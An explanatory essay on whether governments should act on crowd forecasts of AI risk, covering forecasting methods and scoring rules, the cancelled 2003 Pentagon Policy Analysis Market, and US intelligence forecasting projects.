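# Should governments act on crowd forecasts about AI risk?

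## What crowd forecasts are and what acting on them means

A crowd forecast combines the judgements of many people into one probability or estimate. Universities have run crowd forecasts of elections, companies have used them to predict sales, and intelligence agencies have tried them on world events. In recent years, the same methods have been used to estimate when AI systems might match people at most work and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction.

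A government deciding how to respond to AI risks has no past AI catastrophes to count. It can ask individual experts, who disagree, or it can ask a crowd and use the combined answer. Critics worry that acting on a forecast can make it wrong, that people will distort their answers once decisions depend on them, and that officials cannot defend a decision with a number nobody can explain. Judging those worries requires knowing something about how the forecasts are produced.

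### From many judgements to one number

The simplest method is a survey. Researchers ask a sample of people for a probability, usually once, and publish the median answer. Respondents normally face no reward or penalty based on their accuracy. But a survey lets researchers choose whom to ask, and it shows how widely the answers vary.

A prediction poll is a platform where people state probabilities directly, revise them as news comes in, and receive a score when the outcome is known. Metaculus, one of the largest, says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that anyone can sign up, each question has written criteria for deciding the answer, and forecasters can explain their reasoning in comments. A formula then combines the individual probabilities into one.

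In a forecasting tournament, people forecast a set list of questions and the organisers rank or pay them by score. The best known is the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how it competed against other research teams on the same questions. The project popularised the term "superforecaster" for someone selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Tournaments overlap with polls and markets, since a tournament can use either to collect forecasts.

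In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, without having to state a probability. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) surveys early examples, from the University of Iowa's election markets to an internal one at Hewlett-Packard that predicted printer sales better than the firm's usual process. Suppose a contract trades at 70 cents and pays $1 if some government orders the withdrawal of an AI model by the end of next year, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 80 per cent expects to get back 80 cents for every 70 spent, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 60 per cent sells, which pushes the price down. People read the price at which buying and selling balance as a probability, so a price of 70 cents is read as a 70 per cent chance.

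Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that treating a market price as a probability assumes traders care only about their expected winnings, and that this can fail when the event itself changes how much money is worth to them. Human extinction is the extreme case, because a contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worth nothing to its holder.

A prediction market's price can also differ from its traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) modelled traders who each spend a fixed budget, unrelated to their beliefs, on whichever side they think is underpriced. A price of 70 cents then means that 70 per cent of traders think the event more than 70 per cent likely. The average belief across all traders could still be almost anything from 49 per cent (if the other traders think the event impossible) to 91 per cent (if the optimists are certain and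 the rest are just under 70). Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that across a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief, though sometimes biased. Both can be right, because Manski's range covers every possible case and the reply describes typical ones. A 70-cent price can reasonably be read as "about 70 per cent", but it is too imprecise to support a rule that treats 69 per cent differently from 71.

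Unlike surveys, polls and markets can only ask questions with checkable answers, because someone has to settle each one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that platforms therefore replace "reaching human-level AI" with narrower tests, which are easier to pass and so probably make the forecast dates earlier.

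### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast of 70 per cent can be scored, even though it cannot be right or wrong by itself. The two common scores are penalties, so lower is better. Both use the stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

A forecast of 70 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Its logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 1.20. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent. A 1 per cent forecast for an event that then happens gets 0.98 on the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the public platform Good Judgment Open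 uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a person expects the best score by reporting their true belief. For the Brier score the proof is short. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

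Plenty of sensible-looking scores lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of awarding people the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Someone who believes an outcome is 70 per cent likely would then expect 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 points for claiming to be certain. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, devised his score to stop this sort of gaming. He complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for people who want the best expected score, not for those who want to finish first or change a policy.

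Brier's paper also contains an early check of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only about half the occasions when forecasters had put the chance at 80 per cent or more. Brier suggested that these overconfident forecasters adjust their scale.

Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. In another of his examples it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying "30 per cent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The actual forecasts, which moved up and down with the weather, scored 0.19 against 0.42 for the constant one. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Halve his numbers to compare them with the formula above.)

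Scores work much less well for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a certain kind of accident is 1 per cent, and compare a forecaster who says 1 per cent with one who says 0.1 per cent. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.00008, which is too small to notice in any average that includes ordinary questions. Their expected logarithmic scores differ by 0.014, but telling the two forecasters apart with any confidence would still take roughly a thousand settled questions of this kind, which is more than anyone has about AI catastrophes.

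### Combining the answers

Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 60 per cent. The mean is about 14 per cent and the median, the middle answer, is 3 per cent. Either is a reasonable summary. The median is not affected by how far the highest answer is from the others, which is useful if the person who gave it misread the question, but loses information if she knows something the others don't. When answers vary as widely as they do on AI risk, the choice between mean and median can change the crowd's forecast several-fold.

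Platforms usually weight or adjust the forecasts they combine. The main Metaculus forecast is a median that gives recent answers more weight, because old ones become outdated. Metaculus has also published a version that gives more weight to people with better past scores and moves the result further from 50 per cent.

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) tested ways of combining answers from more than 2,000 forecasters on questions about international politics. Averaging the answers and then moving the result towards 0 or 100 per cent gave the lowest errors, while weighting people by intelligence, knowledge and personality tests helped least. Moving the average helps because people who know little about a question tend to answer near 50 per cent. If half the crowd knows nothing and says 50, and the other half has good grounds for saying 90, the average is only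 70.

Crowd forecasts can be collected by poll or by market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Pavel Atanasov, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, compared the two by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to one or the other and having them forecast 261 events. How the forecasts were combined mattered as much as whether they came from a poll or a market. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll. Polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers had discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and corrected for systematic errors.

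Governments can use crowd forecasts more easily for questions about next year's elections than for questions about AI catastrophe. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish methods that work on any set of answers, such as simple averaging, from those that need past performance data. No such data exist for the catastrophe itself. Corrections fitted to ordinary questions can also badly distort forecasts of rare events. One common formula raises the odds to a power. With a power of 3, at the low end of the range Ungar and colleagues used, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 93 per cent, but a 3 per cent chance of disaster becomes 0.003 per cent, a thousandfold cut. Ungar and colleagues warned that the amount of correction they used may not suit every problem. An official who receives a crowd forecast of a rare disaster should therefore ask which formula produced it.

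### Three ways to act on a forecast

"Acting on" a forecast covers arrangements that differ a good deal in how much they bind anyone.

The loosest way to act on a crowd forecast is to treat it as information. Officials read the number along with everything else and don't have to explain what they do with it. Foretell, a crowd forecasting project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, worked this way. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes how its staff broke large scenarios about AI and US–China tension into measurable pieces, such as trade levels and military AI grants, for about 1,000 members to forecast. Foretell published the results for policymakers to use if they chose. Very often, policymakers don't use such forecasts. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), concedes that the platform's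 thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years have had "minimal institutional impact".

A government could instead make the forecast a formal input that officials must answer. A law might require a minister to respond within 60 days whenever the forecast chance of a serious AI accident doubles, either by acting or by publishing reasons for doing nothing. The minister would still decide what to do. The forecasts would need to include reasons, because a probability alone is hard to answer. A critic of prediction markets, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that a market price comes with no rating of confidence in the evidence behind it, because nobody can see why a given trader bought. Under US intelligence standards, the critic notes, analysts are supposed to state that confidence as well as a probability. A poll with written comments partly meets this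 objection.

The most binding option is a tripwire, a level fixed in advance at which a rule requires action. For example, a regulator might have to block the release of an AI model if the forecast chance of disaster, given release, passes 1 per cent. This is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. A tripwire prevents delay and excuses, but it also removes the chance to notice that the forecast is wrong, and it gives everyone affected by the rule a reason to push the forecast to one side of the threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend gentler triggers, which lead to a review of plans when AI systems are observed to have certain capabilities, such as finishing multiweek software projects unaided.

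### When the number should change the decision

All three arrangements need some idea of how high a probability is high enough. The standard answer is a cost-benefit rule. Act when

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost.

The loss a measure can be expected to prevent is the probability of the harm, multiplied by the share of that risk the measure removes and by the loss the harm would cause. Dividing the measure's cost by that share and by the loss gives the break-even probability, above which the measure is worth its cost.

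In a hypothetical example, an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. Incident reporting with some inspections would cost $100 million and remove 1 per cent of the risk, so it would break even if the probability of the disaster were 0.1 per cent. A long halt to the development of the most advanced systems would cost $1 trillion and remove 40 per cent of the risk, so it would break even at a probability of 25 per cent.

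Now suppose one group of forecasters says 0.5 per cent and another says 5 per cent. The table also adds compulsory security and testing for large AI developers, a measure of moderate cost.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit at 0.5% | Expected benefit at 5% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and inspections | $0.1 billion | 1% | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | 0.1% |
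| Compulsory security and testing | $20 billion | 10% | $5 billion | $50 billion | 2% |
| Long halt to development | $1,000 billion | 40% | $20 billion | $200 billion | 25% |

Both groups should favour the inspections and reject the halt. They should disagree only about compulsory security and testing, because the break-even point for that measure lies between their estimates. It is therefore the only one of the three decisions for which a government needs to know which group is right.

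Break-even points this low also affect which track records are useful. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a scoring rule in effect weights possible decisions according to their break-even points. The Brier score weights every point from 0 to 100 per cent equally, so decisions with break-even points below 2 per cent get a fiftieth of the total weight. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to points near 0 and 100 per cent. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent Brier record but almost no evidence of accuracy in the range where the break-even points of cheap and moderately expensive AI measures lie.

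The rule is only as good as the numbers put into it, and a crowd forecast of disaster supplies just one of them. Another is the loss, which is partly a moral judgement. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might put the loss from extinction at a hundred times $10 trillion. The halt would then break even at a probability of 0.25 per cent, and both groups should support it despite disagreeing about the probability. The share of risk removed is also a forecast, and usually a less reliable one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials have made so little use of forecasts partly because a 20 per cent chance of some event is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular policy would change it.

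## The Policy Analysis Market, cancelled in 2003

The Policy Analysis Market was a prediction market on the Middle East, funded by the US Department of Defense. The department cancelled it in July 2003, a day after two senators denounced it as a way of betting on terrorism. Nobody had made a trade yet, so nobody knows whether its prices would have been accurate. The controversy produced most of the objections that people still raise to official forecasts of disaster, and the designers left enough detail to check some of those objections with arithmetic.

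### How the Pentagon came to fund a market

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, funded the Policy Analysis Market. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market, gives its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. In 2000 Michael Foster, an official at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. In May 2001 DARPA called for proposals, in effect asking researchers to show that markets which had worked elsewhere would also work on defence questions.

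Two small firms won contracts that December. One, Net Exchange of San Diego, built the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson says in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* that he came up with the basic concept and put the team together. The team later added the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business, to judge what had happened in each country.

DARPA named the wider programme FutureMAP, for "Futures Markets Applied to Prediction", and in 2002 put it under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. His appointment mattered because he was notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra affair, a 1980s scandal over secret arms sales. His office was also fighting Congress over Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases for signs of terrorist activity.

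The agency had anticipated some of the trouble. The unsolved problems listed on its programme page, DARPA's *FutureMap*, included how to pay traders ethically and legally and how to protect the markets from manipulation. In December 2002, according to the contract notice in SAM Daily (2002), it offered up to $100,000 each for small studies to supplement its existing work, which included exercises for a "red team" to try to break the markets.

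The designers had also considered running the market privately within government. Hanson says they dropped this idea because the law made it hard for agencies to pay one another based on how events turned out, and because no single agency was keen enough to host it. So they planned a public website, where anyone could read the contracts.

### What people would have traded

The market was to cover Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. The team had wanted to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit charged too much per country.

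*The Policy Analysis Market*, a short paper by Polk, Hanson and colleagues for a June 2003 conference, describes three kinds of contract. Each country would have five regional contracts, covering its economic health, civil stability, military posture, economic involvement with the United States and military involvement with the United States. Five global contracts would cover US share prices, US economic output, world trade, deaths from terrorism and US military deaths. "Special event" contracts would cover yes-or-no questions about the near future. Traders would propose these contracts, and staff would approve or reject them.

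The design was unusual because it let people trade on combinations of events. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the market's website. The example covers whether Jordan's monarchy falls and whether the Iraqi government survives a month of war. Each of the four possible combinations has its own contract, which pays $1 if that combination occurs.

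| | Iraqi government survives the month | Iraqi government falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The totals give the chance of each event by itself, so the monarchy has a 35 per cent chance of falling. Dividing a cell by its column total gives a conditional forecast. If the Iraqi government survives the month, the chance that the monarchy falls is 0.30/0.50, or 60 per cent. If the Iraqi government falls, the chance is 0.05/0.50, or 10 per cent. An expert on Jordan could trade on that difference without a view on how the war would go.

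The same method could be applied to American decisions. Hanson's usual example was a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia. Traders would price Saudi stability both with and without a withdrawal, then the effect on neighbouring countries, then the price of oil. Officials could compare the two sets of prices before deciding. (The difference between them need not be the effect of withdrawing, since the troops might leave because unrest had already begun. All decision markets, which are markets meant to guide a choice between policies, have this problem.)

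There are so many possible combinations of events that a trader betting on one may find nobody to trade with. In an early trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". His solution was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell every contract and adjusts the price after each trade. In laboratory tests, groups of six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no questions. The market maker gave more accurate prices than the alternatives.

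A program like this loses money on average because it trades with people who have better information. The team set aside $50,000 for the losses and kept stakes low to protect that sum. Hanson's archive puts the limit at "a few tens of dollars" per bet, but Nextgov reports that he said $100, and Looney gives the same figure.

The opening date is even less certain. Polk and colleagues expected live trading in September 2003. According to the market's website, quoted at length in Wolf's *DARPA's FutureMAP* (2003), registration would open on 1 August and trading on 1 October, with 1,000 traders at first and room for at least 10,000 by January. Hanson says that by late July the actual plan was smaller, with a hundred testers starting on 1 September with $100 each from the organisers, and the public joining on 1 January 2004. He attributes this to doubts about funding, since the Senate had already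 voted to defund Poindexter's whole office over the database project. The organisers probably scaled back the plan without updating the website.

Press reports also confused two budgets. The senators said DARPA had spent $600,000 to $650,000 on the market. The $8 million in many headlines was a request to fund the whole FutureMAP program for two more years.

### 28 and 29 July

Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, both Democrats, called a press conference on Monday 28 July. The transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), shows them working from printouts of the market's website. A sample screen listed possible special events: the overthrow of the king of Jordan, the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack, and US recognition of Palestine. Dorgan called the plan "unbelievably stupid", and Wyden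 called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". Wyden said they were relying on the website alone and had not discussed this particular project with DARPA.

Hanson says that Net Exchange's president had put the examples on the sample screen as colourful illustrations, and that they appeared faintly in the background. In May, DARPA had similarly explained FutureMAP to Congress using the example of a market on whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons.

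Dorgan said the next day that the Pentagon had taken the sample page down within a couple of hours. Hanson recalls that DARPA said nothing in the project's defence, but VOA's *'Terror Futures Market' Reaps Criticism from US Congress* (2003) reports that the Pentagon at first defended the plan as a new way to predict and prevent attacks. Any such defence was brief. On Tuesday the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told a Senate hearing "I share your shock at this kind of program", according to the Sun Journal, and DARPA withdrew the same day.

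DARPA's announcement, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gave two technical doubts from the agency's director: whether adversaries could manipulate the market, and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks. It did not mention indecency. To see the second problem, suppose a trader has good reason to expect an attack and buys the contract. The price rises, the police respond and prevent the attack, and the contract pays nothing. The trader loses her stake even though she was right and may have saved lives. The best-informed traders in a market on AI disasters would lose money in the same way if a government acted on the price and prevented the disaster.

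Within days, a senior defence official told reporters that Poindexter would resign because, as The Washington Times (2003) put it, the furor over Iran-Contra had made "a dispassionate hearing" for his ideas too difficult. Hanson dates the resignation to 30 July, but CBS News reports that Poindexter gave 29 August as his leaving date. All the research in his office ended about two months after the market was cancelled. Net Exchange said in November that it would relaunch the market privately the following spring, according to Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003). Hanson still called the market "a thwarted experiment" in the subtitle of a 2007 article.

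### Did better-informed journalists like it more?

Newspapers immediately adopted the senators' language. *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) lists coverage that includes pieces headlined "Dr. Strangelove caught in bizarre betting parlor" and "Pentagon drowns in its own 'dead pool'".

Hanson thought the coverage was ignorant and tried to show it statistically. Bet On It's *Terrorism Betting Markets* reports that independent raters judged how favourable an impression of the market each of 396 articles gave. Hanson then compared those ratings with six signs that an article was well informed. According to the abstract, reposted in *terrorism futures*, these were whether the article mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, how long after the outcry it appeared, its length, whether it was news or opinion, and the periodical's prestige and publishing frequency. He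 concluded that the informed press had favoured the market. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), thought this confirmed his impression that the daily papers had been scornful and those published less often had been kinder.

Hanson was defending his own project, and at least two of his six signs may have another explanation. Most of the people with first-hand knowledge of the market had built it, so an article that mentioned one of them was likely to give their side, whatever the quality of the rest. Later articles may have been more favorable because the anger had passed, or because economists had by then written in to defend the idea. The study is decent evidence that first reactions were harsher than later ones, but much weaker evidence that the critics were wrong. Their objections have to be judged separately.

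### Could terrorists have made money?

Wyden asked why terrorists would not go online, bet on their own attack and use the winnings to fund the next one. He gave the example of a contract on the assassination of a prime minister that cost 5 cents and paid $1 if the killing took place.

At his price, a $100 stake, the higher of the two reported limits, buys 2,000 contracts. They pay $2,000 if the prime minister dies, a profit of $1,900. If the limit was about $30, the profit is $570. Both figures are too high, because the market maker would have raised the price as the terrorist bought.

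The limit applied to each bet, though, so a determined terrorist could have placed several or recruited friends. The total amount of money in the market was a firmer limit on winnings. A hundred testers with $100 each, plus the $50,000 set aside for the market maker's losses, comes to $60,000, and one person could have taken all of it only by winning every other trader's stake. Even that sum would have been a weak incentive for an assassination. Looney adds that terrorists could already bet on their attacks through ordinary financial markets, and notes that US shares fell 4.9 per cent after the attacks of September 2001.

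Wyden had a stronger case about secrecy, because the website promised that DARPA would not know who the traders were. But Polk and colleagues planned for a bank to hold the money and know each trader's identity, so an investigator could have started with the bank. Public money would have covered the market maker's losses, and some of it could have gone to a terrorist who traded well. Wyden, however, told reporters that losers would pay winners and that he had no evidence of the government paying anyone.

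Looney treats the subsidy as a payment for information. The government loses a little money to people who know something and learns from the prices their trades produce. Wyden's answer was that anyone who knows of a coming attack should call the FBI. The two views conflict only if officials expect the market to expose plots rather than collect small pieces of regional knowledge, and they would have learned very little about a plot from a few dollars of anonymous buying.

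A market on AI disasters would face the same objection whenever a trader could cause the event, for instance by using an AI system to attack a power grid. Low stakes would be as good a defence as they were in 2003. The objection doesn't apply to human extinction, because no trader would survive to collect. Traders would be more likely to profit from inside knowledge of an accident at an AI company, and insider trading is already a problem in prediction markets.

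### Could they have misled the government?

The senators also feared that terrorists would trade to deceive. A group planning an attack might sell the relevant contract to push its price down, or buy contracts on another target to divert attention.

The usual reply is that traders can profit by correcting a false price. If somebody pushes a contract worth 40 cents down to 10, anyone who knows better can buy it, and their buying pushes the price back up. Hanson's team took manipulation seriously enough to run laboratory experiments on it from the start.

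But that reply depends on enough traders knowing better, and Polk and colleagues expected trading to be thin even with 10,000 traders. The limit on stakes that kept a terrorist from earning much also gave honest experts little reason to correct the price, since an afternoon spent on Syrian politics might earn them only thirty dollars. Raising the limit would have attracted more expertise but also let people profit more from an attack, so the designers could not fully answer both of the senators' worries.

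This objection is stronger for AI than it was for terrorism. Terrorists in 2003 would have had to guess whether anyone at the Pentagon was watching a given price. If a forecast above a set threshold triggered limits on a model's release, the developer would know exactly which forecast to push down and how much it would gain by doing so, possibly billions of dollars. It could easily afford to pay a thousand people to lose $100 each on bets that lowered the forecast.

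### Would traders have known anything?

Wyden doubted that the United States had 10,000 experts on the Middle East to fill the planned places. Hanson's colleagues did not need that many, because they assumed that each trader would understand a few issues well and built the combination contracts to bring that knowledge together. Their assumption is reasonable for questions such as whether Egypt's economy will shrink, because diplomats, exporters and journalists each know part of the answer.

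It is much less reasonable for a terrorist plot, which only a few people know about and have every reason to hide. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist who was otherwise sympathetic to the market, told Nextgov that working out which group would attack next was a harder problem for a market. The team's defenders could fairly say that such questions were never the main focus, but DARPA had made that defence difficult by advertising FutureMAP as a way to prevent attacks by predicting them.

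Looney doubted that a small market would perform as well as large financial markets had, and he used two space shuttle accidents to show that even large markets can be right once and wrong the next time. After Challenger exploded in 1986, shares in the company that had made the faulty part fell furthest, months before an official panel identified the cause. After Columbia broke up in 2003, traders again sold the owner of that business most heavily, apparently because they remembered Challenger, and its shares fell by almost 12 per cent. But the suspected cause was foam from a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen by only about 3 per cent.

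With AI, the lack of knowledge has a different cause. Somebody always knows about a terrorist plot, but possibly nobody knows whether a future AI system will escape its developers' control, and if so, no reward will produce the answer. Smaller, nearer-term questions, such as how many serious incidents AI companies will report next year, are more like questions about the Egyptian economy, because thousands of engineers know something relevant.

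### Was it indecent?

Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if another government set up a betting shop on the assassination of an American politician, and how the king of Jordan, an ally, was supposed to react. According to the Congressional Record, Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, warned on the Senate floor of a "market of death" that would soon include American leaders.

Hanson replied that there had been "no intention of trading in individual terrorist attacks" and that the trouble came from unfortunate examples on the website. Looney agrees that assassinations were not officially on the list of likely contracts. Hanson's answer is fair but incomplete for the special events, since traders could have proposed an assassination contract and only the staff's judgement would have stopped it.

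It does not answer what Dorgan said the following day, after he had found the global contracts. He pointed out that the website would let people bet on how many American soldiers would die, at a time when soldiers were dying in Iraq every day (Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003). He was right about the design, since Polk and colleagues had listed US military deaths and deaths from terrorism among the market's five global measures. They had good reason to include them, because a defence department has little use for a forecast of a policy's effects that leaves out casualties.

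Much of the offence came from the market's subject and timing. It concerned living heads of state and soldiers in the field, less than two years after the September 2001 attacks, and it came from an office that Congress already distrusted. A contract on an AI disaster would not name a victim or insult an ally, but it would still pay somebody if people died, and a minister would have to defend that in public.

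Money makes the difference here, and a crowd forecast does not need it. The other firm that DARPA had hired in 2001, Neoteric Technologies, was already running a demonstration market on how many days each month the United States would spend at each level of terrorism alert. Its traders used a made-up currency called Info$, which Wolf notes had no cash value, so a terrorist could not have made money by trading there.

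## Forecasting platforms inside intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies returned to crowd forecasting in 2010, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled its market. Their two projects were a tournament for members of the public and a market on a classified network where officials traded for points, and this time nobody could win money from a death. Each project drew thousands of forecasters without causing a scandal, yet analysts almost never cited the results. Researchers still disagree about how accurate the classified market was, but better accuracy alone would probably not have kept it running.

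### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2010 to 2015 it ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme to find better ways of collecting and combining forecasts. The official case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, describes a contest between five teams from universities and industry, which recruited thousands of participants. Each year they answered about 100 questions, on topics from violent international confrontations to how long leaders would stay in power. Every day the teams sent their combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened.

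IARPA wanted to beat a benchmark, the unweighted average of a comparison group's forecasts, by more than 50 per cent. After two years the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, had beaten it by about 70 per cent, a bigger improvement than the other four teams combined. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's own figures: 60 per cent in the first year, 78 per cent in the second, and between 30 and 70 per cent over its university rivals.

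These percentages refer to Brier scores, which square the gap between forecast and outcome, so the gap itself shrank by less. If the benchmark group's average score had been 0.20, a 70 per cent improvement would bring it down to 0.06. That is roughly the difference between missing by 45 percentage points on a typical question and missing by 24. This is still a large gain, but the benchmark was a plain average of ordinary forecasters. The result therefore shows how much better a well-run crowd can do than a carelessly run one, not how either compares with intelligence analysts.

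Besides using a formula to combine answers, the project gave forecasters a one-hour online course that improved individual accuracy by about 10 per cent, and put them into teams. It was also much better at keeping forecasters than the other four teams, which struggled to recruit and retain enough people for a task that took about an hour a week. Many Good Judgment forecasters spent dozens of hours a week on it, for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. About 60 per cent had graduate degrees. The project regularly told forecasters how accurate they were and gave the best the title of superforecaster. An agency that copied the formula without finding such people would probably see a smaller gain.

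IARPA followed ACE with a competition to combine human forecasters with computer models. IARPA reports that by the time the research ended in May 2020, accuracy had improved by 10 per cent over a human-only baseline.

### A market on the classified network

IARPA also helped to set up the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies. The market opened in 2010. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, describe it as a voluntary market for government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. They traded with points because using money could have given them conflicts of interest. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that 4,300 people made an estimated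 190,000 forecasts, though only a few hundred of them traded regularly.

The market closed because no office would take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments that draw on all the agencies, agreed to run it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside their mandate, which was to research new methods. Funding ran out in 2020. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times in total, or about once for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from an ACE-style poll in a finished report.

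### Did amateurs beat analysts who had secrets?

The best-known claim about these projects, quoted by AI Impacts, is that members of the public using only open sources beat professional analysts with classified information by 25 to 30 per cent. The underlying comparison, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. In it, the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 34.7 per cent better than the classified prediction market.

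That result compares two methods as well as two groups of people. The Good Judgment figure came from a poll with a weighting formula, and the analysts' figure was a market price. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research, points out that the public forecasters did about as well as the analysts when both groups used markets. Much of the gap therefore probably came from the formula. It is also hard to get good prices in a classified market, because only people with clearances can trade and few of them will be interested in any one question.

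Even a tie suggests that secret information gave the analysts little advantage on questions of this kind. It does not show that amateurs can match specialists, because traders in the classified market chose their own questions, and an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

### Was the market more accurate than intelligence reports?

For a government, it matters more whether the market improved on what the agencies already produced. This is hard to test because intelligence reports mostly express probability in words. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to solve this by having experienced analysts turn the words into numbers.

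The study drew 99 questions from 41 reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, in which analysts from several agencies had agreed on a joint view. In a fictional example, a report warns that a country is at greater risk of widespread internal violence and that one armed group might confront another. The matching question is whether, before a set date, fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. Seventy-one of the questions were this precise, and the other 28 kept the vaguer wording of the reports.

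The market's administrators posted the questions for trading. Meanwhile five analysts, none of whom had written the reports, each worked through a share of them. For every question an analyst gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

1. their own forecast, before reading the report
2. the forecast that the report implied
3. the forecast that the report implied, given events since it came out
4. their own forecast, after reading the report

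Stastny and Lehner compared the forecasts that analysts inferred from reports with the market price on the day each analyst answered. With outcomes counted as 0 or 100, the market price was off by 30 percentage points on average, and the forecasts inferred from reports were off by 42.

The traders had fresher news because the market posted its questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. Stastny and Lehner checked whether this explained the market's lead. Letting the readers consider recent events only reduced the reports' average error to 39 points. The market's lead was also smaller after long delays than after short ones, whereas newer information should have made it larger. They concluded that the market was more accurate and that news could explain at most part of its lead.

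In *Too soon to tell…* (2019), Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, reanalysed their data and calculated a Brier score for each kind of forecast. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference from the market.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 | – |
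| Reader's own, before the report | 0.194 | 74% |
| Implied by the report | 0.252 | 0.1% |
| Implied by the report, given later events | 0.238 | 1.2% |
| Reader's own, after the report | 0.150 | 8.7% |

The market is still more accurate than the reports, but no more accurate than five analysts each working alone. It is slightly less accurate than the same analysts after they had read the report, though that difference could well be due to chance. If the market succeeded because it drew on a crowd, individual analysts should not have done as well.

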